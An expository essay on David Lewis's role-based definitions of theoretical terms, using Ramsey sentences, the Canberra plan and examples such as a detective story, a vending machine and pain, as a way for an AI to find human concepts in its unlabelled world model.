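# Defining human concepts by their role in order to find them in an AI's world model

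## How Lewis defines a word by its role

Defining a word by its role means collecting what people commonly say about a thing, treating all of it together as a job description, and letting the word refer to whatever does that job. The philosopher David Lewis developed the method in 1970 for the new terms that scientific theories introduce. He and the philosopher Frank Jackson later applied it to ordinary words such as "pain" and "water". The method also offers one way for an AI that represents the world in its own terms to answer questions that people ask in theirs.

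Any AI that makes forecasts has a world model, which is whatever it uses to represent and predict the world. The model may contain no human vocabulary. For example, an AI that forecasts the events of one street might correctly predict, minute by minute, when a certain door will swing inwards, which bodies will pass through it and how fast a hot iron box at the back will cool. Its model consists of unlabelled quantities learned in training. If a customer asks whether the bakery is open, the model has no entry for "bakery" or "open", though it contains, in some form, everything relevant to the answer. The system lacks a way to get from the word to the right part of the model. A definition would provide one, as long as the words in the definition are already linked to parts of the model.

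### The detective's story

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) set out the logic of the method. Its sequel, *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972), illustrates it with a scene in the style of a country-house murder mystery. A detective explains to the assembled guests that three people, X, Y and Z, conspired to kill Mr. Body. X had been Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields seventeen years before. Y and Z had met in a bar in Reading the previous week. On Tuesday at 11:17 at night, Y climbed to the attic and set a time bomb. Seventeen minutes later, X handed Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. As the bomb exploded, X shot three times into the study through the French windows. The detective goes on to give many more details of this kind.

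The guests have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" used this way, and the detective does not explain them, so the guests can learn what they mean only from the story. Still, by the end they understand the names well enough, because they know what somebody would have to have done to be X.

Now suppose the guests learn that the whole story is true of Colonel Mustard, Mrs. Peacock and Professor Plum, with Plum in the place of X, Peacock in the place of Y and Mustard in the place of Z, and that it is true of no other three people. They will conclude that X is Plum. Lewis's claim is that they have no choice in the matter. The detective reserved the name "X" for whoever occupied a certain role, the facts show that Plum occupied it, and the identity follows by logic. Nobody has to weigh up whether it would be simpler or tidier to suppose that X and Plum are one man. (Lewis thought that bridge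 laws, the statements that identify something named in one scientific theory with something named in another, often follow in the same way.)

An AI that had tracked every movement in the house would be like a guest who knows all about Plum but has only just heard of X. If the AI can understand the story, it can work out who a question about X refers to.

### From a theory to a definition

Lewis first divides words into T-terms and O-terms. A T-term is a word that a particular theory T introduces at a particular time, like "X" in the detective's speech. Every other word is an O-term. The O stands for "old" or "original", and Lewis warns readers not to read it as "observational".

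Earlier philosophers of science had tried to sort words by whether they refer to things we can observe, but they never found a clear dividing line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013), critics objected that if observation excludes the use of instruments, a person who wears glasses observes nothing through them. They also pointed out that Newton applied colour words, which are surely observational, to particles of light too small to see. Rudolf Carnap, the logical empiricist who relied on the distinction, granted that observability is a matter of degree. Lewis avoids the difficulty by asking only whether we understood a word before the theory was introduced. These old words can include mathematical terms, "because" and "it is a law that", and we can understand a word without being able to analyse it.

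Lewis's method makes it considerably easier to define "bakery" for a machine, because the definition can use "shop", "bread" and "sell" and does not have to describe everything in terms of patches of colour. But Lewis could assume that his readers understood the old words, because they already spoke the language. A machine needs some prior connection between those words and its model, and his method does not supply it.

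The next step is to put the theory into one sentence, which Lewis calls its postulate. If the theory comes as a list of statements, he joins them with "and". He also turns every T-term into a name. In place of a new adjective F he uses the noun "F-hood" with an old phrase such as "has the property", so that "the wire is charged" becomes "the wire has the property charge". He loses nothing by this, because a name can stand for a property, a state, a substance or a quantity as well as for a person, and it means that all the new words will later leave gaps of the same shape. With the new names on display, the postulate looks like this:

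T[t₁ … tₙ]

In the country house example, n is 3, the names t₁, t₂ and t₃ are "X", "Y" and "Z", and T[ ] stands for the rest of the story, which uses only words the guests already know. Lewis assumes that the postulate is false if any of the new names refers to nothing. By contrast, "There is no such substance as phlogiston" is true because "phlogiston" names nothing. But a person who introduces words by using them, as the detective does, is committed to there being something for them to name.

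Putting a variable in place of each new name gives what Lewis calls the realization formula:

T[x₁ … xₙ]

This is a form with blanks in it. Any list of n items that makes the form true when they fill the blanks in order is a realization of the theory. Plum, Peacock and Mustard realize the detective's story, but Peacock, Plum and Mustard do not, because that order would put Plum in the attic.

If we now prefix "there are some items such that" to the formula, we get the Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

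∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁ … xₙ]

Someone who asserts the Ramsey sentence claims that the theory has at least one realization but does not say what it is. The detective could have begun with "There exist X, Y and Z such that …" and told the same story, and Lewis remarks that this would have made little difference to the guests. The reason, which Ramsey recognized, is that the postulate and the Ramsey sentence logically imply exactly the same O-sentences, which are sentences without the new names. The guests could therefore infer the same things about attics, pipes and gunshots from either version.

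An AI's world model could therefore have the full content of the detective's theory without any label for X. But O-sentences are about more than what a camera would record, so a model might predict every visible event in the house correctly and still imply that no three people did what the detective says. In that case, the model implies that the Ramsey sentence is false, and nothing in it fits X. Good prediction makes it likely, but not certain, that something in the model fits our words.

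The Ramsey sentence contains no T-terms, so it can do nothing to give them a meaning. For that Carnap had used a conditional, which Lewis calls the Carnap sentence:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁ … xₙ] → T[t₁ … tₙ]

In the detective's story, the Carnap sentence is "if any three people did all these things, then X, Y and Z did them." A guest could accept this without believing any of the story. The Carnap sentence implies no O-sentences except truths of logic, and together with the Ramsey sentence it is equivalent to the postulate. Carnap therefore proposed splitting every theory in two, with the Ramsey sentence as its claim about the world and the Carnap sentence as a stipulation about its words.

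Lewis liked the division but thought that the Carnap sentence left too much unsettled. He asked what the new names should stand for in each of the situations that can arise, and gave these verdicts:

- **The theory has exactly one realization.** The names stand for its members, in order. On this Lewis and Carnap agree.
- **It has none.** The names stand for nothing. The Carnap sentence is silent here, since its "if" clause is false. Lewis makes an exception for a near-realization, a list that fits a slightly corrected theory: if Y really went up to the attic at 11:37, the detective has made a small mistake, and "Y" still names the person who went.
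- **It has several.** Again the names stand for nothing, and the theory counts as false. By the Carnap sentence, they would stand for the members of one of the realizations, with no way of telling which.

The story has several realizations if, for example, the guests find it equally true of Green, White and Scarlet and of Green, Peacock and Scarlet. When two people fill a role, there is no such person as "the occupant" of that role. A storyteller can sometimes prevent this by adding detail. If the detective had said that X watched Y hand Z a candlestick at 9:17, when those three were alone in the billiard room, no second trio could have fitted. But Lewis requires only that exactly one list fits as things actually are, even if a second could fit in some other conceivable situation.

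With these verdicts in hand he can write an explicit definition for each new word. The definition of the first is:

t₁ = the y₁ such that ∃y₂ … ∃yₙ ∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (T[x₁ … xₙ] ↔ (x₁ = y₁ & … & xₙ = yₙ))

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The part in brackets, with the "for all" in front of it, holds when the list y₁ … yₙ realizes the theory and no other list does. The rest of the formula picks out the first member of that list. So "X" means the first member of the one and only trio of whom the story is true. The definitions of t₂, t₃ and the others differ only in the place on the list from which they take their item. In the 1972 paper Lewis shortens the whole set to a single line, with t for all the names together and x for all the variables:

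t = the x such that T[x]

Under these definitions, to assert the theory is to claim that it has exactly one realization. This is slightly stronger than the Ramsey sentence, which claims only that the theory has at least one. Lewis accepted the stronger claim because a detective who uses names as though each belonged to a definite person has already implied that each name belongs to exactly one person.

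Hilary Putnam had objected that on this sort of account, the words of a refuted theory become meaningless. Lewis answers by comparing them to descriptions that fail to name anything. "The moon of Venus" names nothing because Venus has no moon, and "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. Both phrases still make sense, and we know what they would have named had the planets been different. Lewis also chose a system of logic, due to Dana Scott, in which an identity statement is true when the terms on both sides name nothing, so the definition of "X" stays true whether or not there is an X. This is useful for a question-answering machine, because when a search for X fails, the definition still fixes what would have counted as success, and so the question still makes sense.

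The definition also allows different things to fill the role in different circumstances. Lewis compares a T-term with the phrase "the physical property detected by" the instrument with a certain number in a certain catalogue. The phrase might name the property of fluorescing in ultraviolet light, but it would have named some other property if the publisher had numbered the instruments differently. One definition can therefore serve for AIs with very different models, though the correct result may differ completely from one AI to another.

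### Why the definitions do not run in a circle

An obvious worry about defining several words at once is that the definitions will be circular. Suppose a dictionary defines X as the person who gave Z a lead pipe, and Z as the person to whom X gave it. If it has no other entries, a reader who looks up either word will have to keep going back and forth between the two.

Lewis's definitions avoid circularity because no T-term appears on the right-hand side of any of them. Where the story of X mentions Z, the definition of "X" has a variable bound by a quantifier, and the remaining ordinary words are ones the reader already understands, such as "pipe", "attic" and "Tuesday". The reader therefore doesn't need to know who Z is before finding out who X is. He looks for three people who together fit the whole story, and finding them identifies all three at once.

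In *Platitudes and Metaphysics* (2005), the philosopher Daniel Nolan uses belief and desire as a more consequential example. Beliefs lead to action only together with desires, and vice versa, so it is hard to explain either without mentioning the other. We therefore define both at once, in a single sentence. It claims that two kinds of state exist, that states of either kind tend to produce rational behaviour when they combine with states of the other, and that all of these states have a content (they are about something). Nolan takes "action" and "content" as already understood and leaves his sentence unfinished, ending it with "and".

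Because that sentence joins belief and desire with "and", it treats the two kinds exactly alike. If a pair of kinds satisfies it, the same pair in the opposite order does too. That makes two realizations, and by Lewis's verdict neither "belief" nor "desire" would then name anything. Whoever completes the list has to add a platitude that treats the two differently, for instance that looking at a thing tends to change what one believes about it more directly than what one wants. Defining words together is not circular, but it works only if the platitudes differ enough in how they treat the words for us to tell which kind each word names.

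If no trio fits the detective's story, or comes close, then none of the three names refers to anyone. A machine also can't search its model for X alone, because the test applies to whole lists of candidates. With a thousand candidates and three T-terms there are a billion ordered lists, so the search would need to use the old words to narrow the candidates early. For example, few people in the house were in a bar in Reading last week, so that detail of the story would rule out most of them.

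Lewis did allow for another kind of circle. One can define the sensation of red, roughly, as the state that red things tend to cause in a person who looks at them in good light, and define red as the property of things that tends to cause that sensation. He thought that both definitions might be correct. But no person or machine could learn both meanings from these two definitions alone. If a machine's designer uses "red" as an old word to locate the sensation, the machine must already have some other way of knowing what "red" means.

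### The Canberra plan

A definition of "electron" can start from the theory physicists have written down, but nobody ever proposed the theory of bakeries, or of belief. For mental words, Lewis suggested in 1972 that we assemble the theory ourselves from platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. He acknowledged that no prehistoric genius had invented a theory of the mind and introduced "pain" and "belief" as its technical terms. That story is a myth, but his working hypothesis was that the words mean what they would have meant if it were true.

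Lewis did not require every platitude to hold, because common opinion is often a little wrong. He thought it better to take as the postulate a long "or" sentence that lists every way most of the platitudes could be true together. If there were four platitudes and three counted as most, anything that satisfied at least three would fit the definition.

Philosophers call this method the Canberra plan, after the Australian capital, where Jackson and others practised it. Nolan traces the name to a 1996 paper by Huw Price and John O'Leary-Hawthorne and adds that it was at first a term of derision. He breaks the plan into two steps. The philosopher first collects the platitudes about a subject and joins them to specify a role, then turns to our best theory of the world to see what, if anything, plays that role. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis compared the first step to drawing up a job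 description. We need conceptual analysis to write the description, but not to learn about the holder of the job, which we can investigate as we would anything else.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a platitude. Nolan describes views ranging from those that include every sentence we accept about the subject to those that include only what a person must believe to be competent with the word. The strict standard suits "bachelor", since someone who denied that bachelors are unmarried would seem not to know the word. It suits "cat" much less well, because it is hard to name anything a person must believe about cats to be able to tell which animals are cats. Platitudes also don't have to be true. Competent speakers can agree on what caloric fluid, the supposed substance of heat, would have done if it had existed.

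The choice matters because a longer list of platitudes is harder to satisfy. Lewis noted that strengthening a theory reduces the risk that several things fit it but increases the risk that nothing does. Defining a bakery only as a shop that sells bread would include supermarkets, while adding the strict condition that the baker rises before dawn may exclude every bakery on the street. The usual remedy is to give some platitudes more weight than others and accept whatever fits best, provided that it fits well enough. Nolan admits that this weighing is more an art than a science. An AI would need explicit instructions for it, or would need to learn it from people who do it without being able to explain how.

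The second step requires an existing description of the world. Nolan stresses that this limits the method. When two philosophers disagree about what exists, as a dualist and a physicalist do about the mind, they cannot settle the matter by comparing candidates for a role, because one believes in candidates that the other does not. With an AI, the world model provides the description, so the same limitation applies. A definition can only pick out something the model already contains. If something is missing, the search will return nothing or the next best candidate, however good the platitudes are.

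Lewis did not think the plan worked for every word. His counterexample was causation. A boot sends a football through the goalposts, and a dinner with too little carbohydrate brings on low blood sugar. Both are cases of causing, but the mechanisms have almost nothing in common, and there are many others. If we look for what occupies the causation role, we may find a long list of different relations. Yet one of the platitudes about causation is that it is a single thing, common to all these mechanisms. We would still need to know what unifies the list, and Lewis thought we could find out only by analysing causation itself. The same problem arises for other words. An AI's model may well treat a dozen things that one human word covers as entirely separate. A search for the single item that plays the role will then go wrong, even though the model describes each of the dozen correctly.

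### Two places to search

In the second step of the plan, a philosopher consults physics, chemistry or brain science. An AI's designer has two different things to consult, which are easy to confuse.

One place to search is the world as the model describes it. In this outward search, the designer treats the model as a theory about streets, doors and loaves, and asks whether anything it describes does what bakeries do. If the search succeeds, the designer finds a thing in the world under the model's own description, perhaps a certain arrangement of matter at a certain place. The system can then answer the customer by working out what the model implies about that thing. The guests in the drawing room searched outward when they looked for people and found Plum.

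The other place to search is inside the model. A neural network has a great deal of internal activity, from which a simple rule can often compute a quantity that varies with the input. Such a quantity is called a feature. In an inward search, the designer looks for a feature that behaves as an internal stand-in for bakeries should. If the search succeeds, the system uses that feature as a gauge and reads it to answer the customer.

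Platitudes such as "bakeries sell bread" are true of bakeries but not of features in a neural network, so the designer has to rewrite them for the inward search. Each statement about bakeries becomes a statement about a feature that stands in for bakeries. For example, the feature is high when the input shows a shop with loaves in the window, and when it is high, the network predicts customers in the morning. Common knowledge supplies the original platitudes but hardly any of the replacements, because ordinary speakers have no shared opinions about the insides of networks. The inward search therefore loses part of the appeal of Lewis's method, which was that everyone who uses the word already has the definition.

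In return, the inward search requires less knowledge at the start, because its old words can come from the system's inputs and outputs, which people can observe. To search outward, one must be able to read the model as a description of something and know which parts of that description correspond to "shop", "bread" and "sell". If the model is made of unlabelled numbers, working that out may be most of the original problem.

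The two searches can also give different results. A model may describe a bakery fully and correctly using hundreds of features, none of which tracks bakeries by itself, so that the outward search succeeds and the inward one fails. Or a feature may correlate with bakeries throughout the tests because it tracks the smell of yeast, and then respond the same way to a brewery. Similarly, a detective who searches a cabinet of index cards for the one with the most links to the attic, the pipe and the bar in Reading will probably find Plum's card. But the card is not Plum, it may describe Plum inaccurately, and a suspect may have no card at all.

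The distinction disappears for questions about the machine itself, such as which state it is in or what it will do with the next input. These questions are about the machine's internal parts, so statements about its states apply to those parts without rewriting.

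## Finding the states of a vending machine in a description of its parts

A simple machine is a good first test of the method, because its makers can write down everything they mean by the names of its states. Lewis's first example of reduction, the explanation of one theory by another, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* is also a machine. He imagined a theory whose laws all have the same form: when the machine is in a certain state and gets a certain input, it produces a certain output and goes into a certain next state. The names of the states are the T-terms. Later someone opens the machine and describes its insides, and we want to find the states in that description.

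Lewis left his machine unspecified. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), describes one that is small enough to work through completely. It sells a drink for 10 cents, accepts nickels (5 cents) and dimes (10 cents), and has two states, S1 and S2:

| | In S1 | In S2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A nickel goes in** | No output; go to S2 | A drink; go to S1 |
| **A dime goes in** | A drink; stay in S1 | A drink and a nickel; go to S1 |

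We can work out from the table that the machine is in S2 when it is holding 5 cents towards the next drink, but the word "holding" isn't in the table. As Block (2007) points out in *What Is Functionalism?*, apart from expressions like "emit" and "go to", the only words we have to understand beforehand are the O-terms "nickel", "dime" and "Coke" (the drink in his version). We learn only how S1 and S2 relate to coins, drinks and each other, so they could be two positions of a lever or two levels of charge.

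### Sixteen ways to divide the settings

Suppose an AI has learned to predict one of these machines from its parts. Its model contains a cabinet light and a latch inside the coin mechanism, each of which can be on or off. (These would be unlabelled quantities in the model, but names make the example easier to follow.) A daylight sensor controls the light. If a nickel arrives while the latch is off, the latch turns on and nothing comes out. If a nickel arrives while the latch is on, a drink comes out and the latch turns off. A dime always releases a drink and leaves the latch off. If the latch was on when the dime arrived, a nickel also drops into the return tray.

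Nothing in the model is called S1 or S2. The light and the latch together have four possible settings, and each setting could belong to either state, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them. Two put every setting into the same state, and eight separate one setting from the other three. Of the remaining six, which put two settings in each state, two divide by the light, two by the latch, and two by whether the light and the latch match. These come in pairs because we can swap the labels S1 and S2.

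The effect of a nickel rules out fifteen of the possible divisions. In the table, a nickel produces nothing in S1 and a drink in S2. In the model, a nickel produces nothing whenever the latch is off, so both settings with the latch off must belong to S1. It produces a drink whenever the latch is on, so the other two settings must belong to S2. This division by the latch also fits the rest of the table. A nickel turns the latch on if it was off and off if it was on, while a dime always leaves the latch off and returns change if the latch was on. If S2 were "light on" instead, a nickel would have to produce a drink every evening, even with the latch off.

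Usually we have to look further ahead. If the price were 20 cents, the machine would give no output for either coin, whether it held nothing or 5 cents. Those two states differ only in which states they lead to, so we couldn't tell them apart until a second coin went in. We therefore have to search for all the states together. Even in the 10-cent machine, as Block notes, a full account of S1 has to refer to S2, because part of what makes a state S1 is that a nickel moves the machine to S2.

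### A lamp that copies the latch

Now suppose an engineer adds a small lamp to the front of the machine and wires it to copy the latch, so that customers can see whether the machine is holding a nickel. Three parts have eight possible settings and 2⁸ = 256 divisions. But the machine only ever reaches four of the eight settings, because the lamp always agrees with the latch. If we read the table as a record of what happens while the machine runs, it determines where those four go, and we can put the other four wherever we like. Sixteen divisions therefore fit the record perfectly, including the division by the latch and the division by the lamp.

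This is a serious problem under Lewis's rule that a theory's names refer to nothing when several lists of things fit the theory. The machine had states S1 and S2 yesterday, but under the rule it would have lost them when the engineer added a lamp.

The solution is to read the table as describing what the coins and the states cause. Lewis had already insisted on a causal reading for experiences such as pain in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (Lewis, 1966). He wanted the definition of an experience to list its typical causes and effects and leave out "mere accompaniments". In an example very close to ours, he points out that a motor's "power on" light doesn't make the motor go, even if a law guarantees that the light is on exactly when the current flows.

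We can apply the causal reading by setting the lamp by hand. If we unscrew the bulb while the latch is on, the lamp is off, but a nickel still buys a drink. If we light the lamp from a battery while the latch is off, the machine still keeps the nickel and gives nothing. Both results contradict the table if "lamp off" is S1. Moving the latch changes what the next nickel buys, whether the lamp is on or off. These interventions produce the four settings that the machine never reaches by itself, and in all four the output depends on the latch, so only the division by the latch fits the table.

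Lewis did not propose this test. He observed that if a cause were anything regularly followed by its effect, the light would count as a cause of the motor's running. He concluded that the regularity theory of causation needed correcting, and he assumed that a satisfactory correction existed without giving one.

An AI that learned about the machine only by watching it would always have seen the lamp's state match the latch's, so it could predict every sale correctly from the lamp. Then the bulb burns out, and a customer who has just put in a nickel asks whether one more will get her a drink. If the system identified S2 with "lamp on", it will wrongly tell her no. To avoid this mistake, the model has to imply something about what would happen if someone changed only the lamp, as a model of the wiring would. A list of correlations isn't enough, because it doesn't imply anything about such a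 change.

More than one part can pass the test. Suppose the latch releases drinks through a relay, an electrical switch that closes when the latch goes on. Moving either the latch or the relay by hand changes what the next coin buys, so both pass. The table can't distinguish them because it doesn't describe the individual links in the causal chain. We could add a line to the table about what the coin strikes first, or we could accept an answer based on either part, since both give the same answer unless the relay sticks.

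### Why the identity needs no further assumption

We have found that the latch fits the table. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* argues that we need no further step to conclude that S1 *is* the latch's being off, although philosophers of science commonly thought we did.

Lewis writes T for the theory that introduced the names and T* for the richer theory that later explains it. Here T is the table and T* is the model of the parts. Let ρ₁ … ρₙ be names that T* can supply for the items that do the work, such as "latch off" and "latch on". The names may be long descriptions built out of the vocabulary of T*. What he calls the reduction premise is then:

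T[ρ₁ … ρₙ]

In our example, this means that "latch off" and "latch on", in that order, fit the table. The auxiliary reduction premise is:

∀x₁ … ∀xₙ (T[x₁ … xₙ] ↔ (ρ₁ = x₁ & … & ρₙ = xₙ))

The auxiliary premise means that a list of items fits the table if and only if it is the list ρ₁ … ρₙ. The reduction premise already establishes that this list fits, so the auxiliary premise adds only that no other list does. Neither premise contains a T-term, so an AI that has never seen the names S1 and S2 could derive both from its own model.

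The rest is short:

1. "S1" names the first member of the one and only pair of states that fits the table. This is its definition.
2. The pair "latch off" and "latch on" fits the table, and no other pair does. The model of the parts implies this.
3. Therefore S1 is the latch's being off, and by the same reasoning S2 is its being on.

The identities in the last line are bridge laws, and they follow from the definition and the model alone. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* applies the same reasoning to a bicycle lock. We call a combination lock unlocked when it is in the state that setting the combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open when someone pulls it gently. Suppose we learn that the lock contains a row of slotted discs, that setting the combination lines up the slots, and that the lock then opens when pulled gently. Then for locks of this kind, being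 unlocked is having the slots in line. The lock is in a single state, rather than a mechanical state and an "unlocked" state that happen always to occur together.

On the usual view of reduction, which Lewis summed up as "Identifications are made, not found," an engineer who knows all about the latch can either add the bridge laws to her account of the parts and derive the table, or leave them out and accept the table as a separate theory. She picks whichever body of theory is simpler, more systematic or more credible overall.

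*How to Define Theoretical Terms* shows how the theory of the parts could imply the bridge laws. The argument for the usual view was that it never could, because the bridge laws contain the names S1 and S2 and the theory of the parts doesn't. The paper replaces the names with their definitions, so "S1 is the latch's being off" becomes "the first member of the only pair that fits the table is the latch's being off". That sentence contains no new vocabulary, so the theory of the parts can imply it. If it does, the engineer has no choice to make about the bridge laws. She already considered simplicity when she accepted her theory of the machine's insides.

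If the richer theory implies that something fits the role but not that nothing else does, we have to strengthen the theory before the identity follows. Lewis admitted that if we do this by adding exactly the sentences needed, it hardly matters whether we say the bridge laws were assumed or derived. He did not know whether most reductions in science work without such strengthening. His disagreement with the usual view is therefore about whether our theories are ever strong enough to imply the auxiliary premise.

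His second example suggests that they sometimes are. A physiologist proposes that certain hormones regulate certain processes in the body. She doesn't know what the hormones are made of, but she specifies which cells secrete them, under what conditions, and how they affect the rates of particular chemical reactions. Later, biochemists find substances with known formulas that do all this. To rule out other candidates, they also have to know, for example, that a certain gland secretes only the substance with a certain formula. Lewis remarks that we often do know such things.

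The 1972 sequel describes a shortcut. Anyone who accepts the old theory already accepts that exactly one list of items fits it, as with the detective's story. To derive the identity, they need only add what Lewis calls a weak reduction premise, that this particular list fits. His strong reduction premise, that this list and no other fits, gives the identity without the old theory. The shortcut lets a machine search stop at the first match, but it is reliable only if the old theory has a single realization. If we read the table as a mere record, one search might stop at the latch and another at the lamp. We could then deduce from their combined results that the latch's being off is the same state as the lamp's being off, which anyone could disprove by inspecting the machine's parts.

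Hilary Putnam had discussed machines in much the same terms before Lewis did, but *An Argument for the Identity Theory* notes that Putnam did not equate the states in the table with the states of the parts. There is good reason to hesitate, since another machine might keep track of the nickel with an electric charge. As Block argues, it is hard to think of a physical property shared by all and only the machines that fit the table. Lewis could accept this, because he distinguished a state from the attribute of being in whatever state occupies the role. Two machines can share the attribute while one has a latch and the other a charge. So the bridge law covers only machines of one design, and an AI would have to repeat the search for the next design.

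It is still useful to know that S2 is the latch's being on. Suppose the machine has run out of drinks, and a customer puts in her second nickel while the latch is on. Nothing comes out. According to the table, a nickel produces nothing only in S1, so someone who relied on the table alone would conclude that the machine had been in S1. Lewis defines a state by what it *typically* causes, so the machine can be in a state even when something prevents that state's usual effects. An AI that knows what S2 is can check the latch and tell the customer that the machine was holding her first nickel and the shelf is empty.

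### What the AI's model has to contain

Lewis assumed that the new theory and the richer one had both been introduced with the same O-terms. This is reasonable for two scientific theories, but nobody introduced the AI's model in words. Somebody therefore has to find nickels, dimes and drinks in the model before searching it for S1.

A mistake in the dictionary can make the search fail even when the table and the model are both correct. Suppose the designer swaps the two coins, so that "nickel" refers to the model's quantity for the dime and "dime" to its quantity for the nickel. The table requires a state in which a "nickel" produces nothing. But in the model, a dime always produces a drink, so none of the sixteen divisions fits. The designer might wrongly conclude that the machine has no state S1.

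We also can't avoid the problem by treating the coins and the drink as unknowns and searching for anything with the right pattern. A machine that charges a dollar and takes half-dollars and dollars has exactly the same pattern. Many other things in a large model might have it too, including some that have nothing to do with selling. Block describes theories of this kind as "tacking down" the states only at the periphery, through the inputs and outputs, so if those are unknown too, the table could fit many systems.

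For a vending machine, the inputs and outputs are fairly easy to find. The designer can drop in a hundred nickels and see which quantities in the model change each time. Several will, including the weight of the coin box, a click, and the shadow of a hand over the slot. He can then vary these one at a time, as we did with the lamp and the latch, to decide which one corresponds to the nickel.

The list of O-terms also includes "causes". For his account of the mind, Lewis requires enough old words to describe stimuli, responses, and the causal relations among these and states of an unspecified nature. The table also needs causal vocabulary. If nothing in the model corresponds to one thing causing another, the designer can find the coin, the drink, the latch and the lamp but has no way to choose between the last two.

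Finally, the model has to be complete enough to support the auxiliary premise. A list of parts doesn't imply that there are no other parts. Similarly, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* that a full physical description of the world doesn't rule out angels. They therefore add a "that's-all" statement that the world contains only what the description implies.

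Because we read the table causally, a vending machine needs only a weaker condition. S2 has to help produce drinks, so an angel that sat in the cabinet and did nothing could not be S2 in place of the latch. The model only has to imply that it describes everything that helps produce drinks. Lewis thought we know roughly this about ordinary electromechanical machines. Our beliefs about them seem to imply that the only states responsible for their outputs are ones we can describe in terms of the positions and momenta of moving parts, currents and voltages.

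An AI's model could fall short of this and still make correct predictions. If the relay always follows the latch, a model that leaves out the relay will predict every drink correctly. But it will also imply that only the latch fits the table, and the system will derive the bridge law from that false premise. To find the error, someone would have to hold the latch still and look for anything else that changes what a coin buys, because more observation of the machine in normal use would not reveal it.

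## Finding belief and pain in a brain or a computer

The maker of a vending machine can write out a table of its states, but nobody can do this for a person, so Lewis used the platitudes about belief, desire and pain instead. If this works, an AI that models a patient only as cells and signals could still say whether the patient is in pain.

### Everyday psychology as a theory

Lewis's platitudes mostly describe causes and effects. He suggested roughly this form: when a person in a certain combination of mental states receives a certain stimulus, they tend, with some probability, to enter certain further mental states and make certain movements as a result. The rows of Block's table have nearly the same form, but Lewis's platitudes allow a person to be in many states at once and give only tendencies. Lewis also included classifications, such as "toothache is a kind of pain."

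For pain, a very short list might be:

- Damage to the body tends to cause pain.
- Pain tends to cause a desire for it to stop.
- A person who desires something, and believes that a movement will bring it about, tends to make that movement.
- A person in pain tends to believe that he is in pain.

Suppose an AI has a detailed model of a woman's nervous system, made of unlabelled quantities. She touches a hot stove, and someone asks the AI whether she is in pain. If the definition of pain mentioned only damage and movement, the AI would identify her withdrawal reflex as pain. The damage triggers signals that run from her hand to her spinal cord and back, and these pull the hand away before she feels anything. The other platitudes about pain exclude this reflex, because it doesn't make her want anything or combine with her beliefs. Pain does both, so it sends her to the tap if she believes that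 cold water helps burns, and to the fridge if she believes that butter does. The AI therefore has to find pain, belief and desire together, and pain's links to belief and desire do more to identify it than its links to skin and muscle.

Lewis treated belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, just as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The search therefore needs only one T-term for belief, rather than one for each of the endlessly many beliefs a person can have. The platitudes about belief then hold for every proposition. An AI that has found belief in the woman's brain can read off what she believes, whether about stoves or butter.

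Once the search succeeds, the identity follows as it did for the latch. "Pain" means the state that fills a certain causal role, so if physiologists discover that neural state N fills that role, then pain is neural state N.

Philosophers usually write "C-fibre firing" for N. C-fibres are real nerve fibres, but the phrase is a placeholder for whatever physiologists eventually find.

Lewis admitted that he had not tested his hypothesis about what mental words mean, but he offered one piece of evidence for it. Many philosophers had found some form of behaviourism plausible, which is roughly the view that being in a mental state is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Lewis thought they were partly right, because the platitudes that link pain to behaviour do seem true by definition. In his view, though, the definition guarantees only that either pain does not exist or most of the platitudes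 about it are true. This evidence is fairly weak, since a belief that nobody has ever had reason to question can also seem true by definition.

The definitions also affect what an AI's explanations imply. Suppose an AI tells us that the woman went to the tap because she believed water would help. On Lewis's account, she can have a belief only if some state in her occupies the belief role, and a state can occupy that role only if it has lawful connections with behaviour. The explanation therefore implies general laws, although it mentions only facts about her. An AI that predicted her walk to the tap from nerve signals would have to check that those laws hold of her before it could justifiably say that she acted on a belief.

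Defining all the mental words together creates a problem, which Lewis showed by asking whether a person can believe he is in pain when he isn't. The pain and the belief are two states, so it seems that one could occur without the other. Suppose we rule this out with a compulsory platitude that nobody ever believes he is in pain unless he is. If the state we had taken for the belief then occurs once without the pain in some patient, no list of his states satisfies the theory, and it follows that he has no beliefs, desires or pains at all. Lewis neither endorsed nor rejected such a strict platitude. It would be a bad idea for a machine search, because a single misfire in a patient's brain would lead the AI to report that he has no mind.

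### The madman and the Martian

Like the names of the vending machine's states, "pain" could name either the state that plays its role, here state N, or the condition of being in some state that plays that role. Lewis took it to name the state, while Putnam and many other functionalists took it to name the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* notes that Lewis called his view an identity theory even though it motivated what philosophers now call analytic functionalism. For ordinary people the choice makes no difference, since anyone in state N is in a state that plays the role.

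In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis described two creatures that feel pain. The madman is a human whose pain has unusual causes and effects. Moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't want to stop it. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but he has no neurons. When you pinch him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid, and this makes him groan and try to get you to stop. In *Mad Pain Martian Pain*, Alter, Howell and Kind present the pair as a puzzle for physicalists, who hold that everything is physical. The puzzle is how their theory can allow both for pain without its typical role and for pain in a creature with a different physiology.

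Lewis wanted to say that both the madman and the Martian are in pain. In a 1972 footnote, he had already allowed that pain might be identical to a neural state only in one species, or only in one person. In 1980 he proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that occupies the role of pain *for the appropriate population*. The madman qualifies because his C-fibres are firing, which is the state that plays this role in humans generally, and the Martian qualifies because the swelling of the cavities plays it in Martians.

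Lewis weighed four considerations in choosing the population. It should preferably be us, since "pain" is our word; the creature should belong to it; the creature should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. The madman is exceptional among humans, and the Martian is not one of us, but in each case the other three considerations settle the matter. There could also be a mad Martian, whose cavities swell when he exercises and who then does mathematics. Only two considerations favour counting him with the Martians, that he is one of them and that they are a natural kind, and Lewis's view requires that these be enough.

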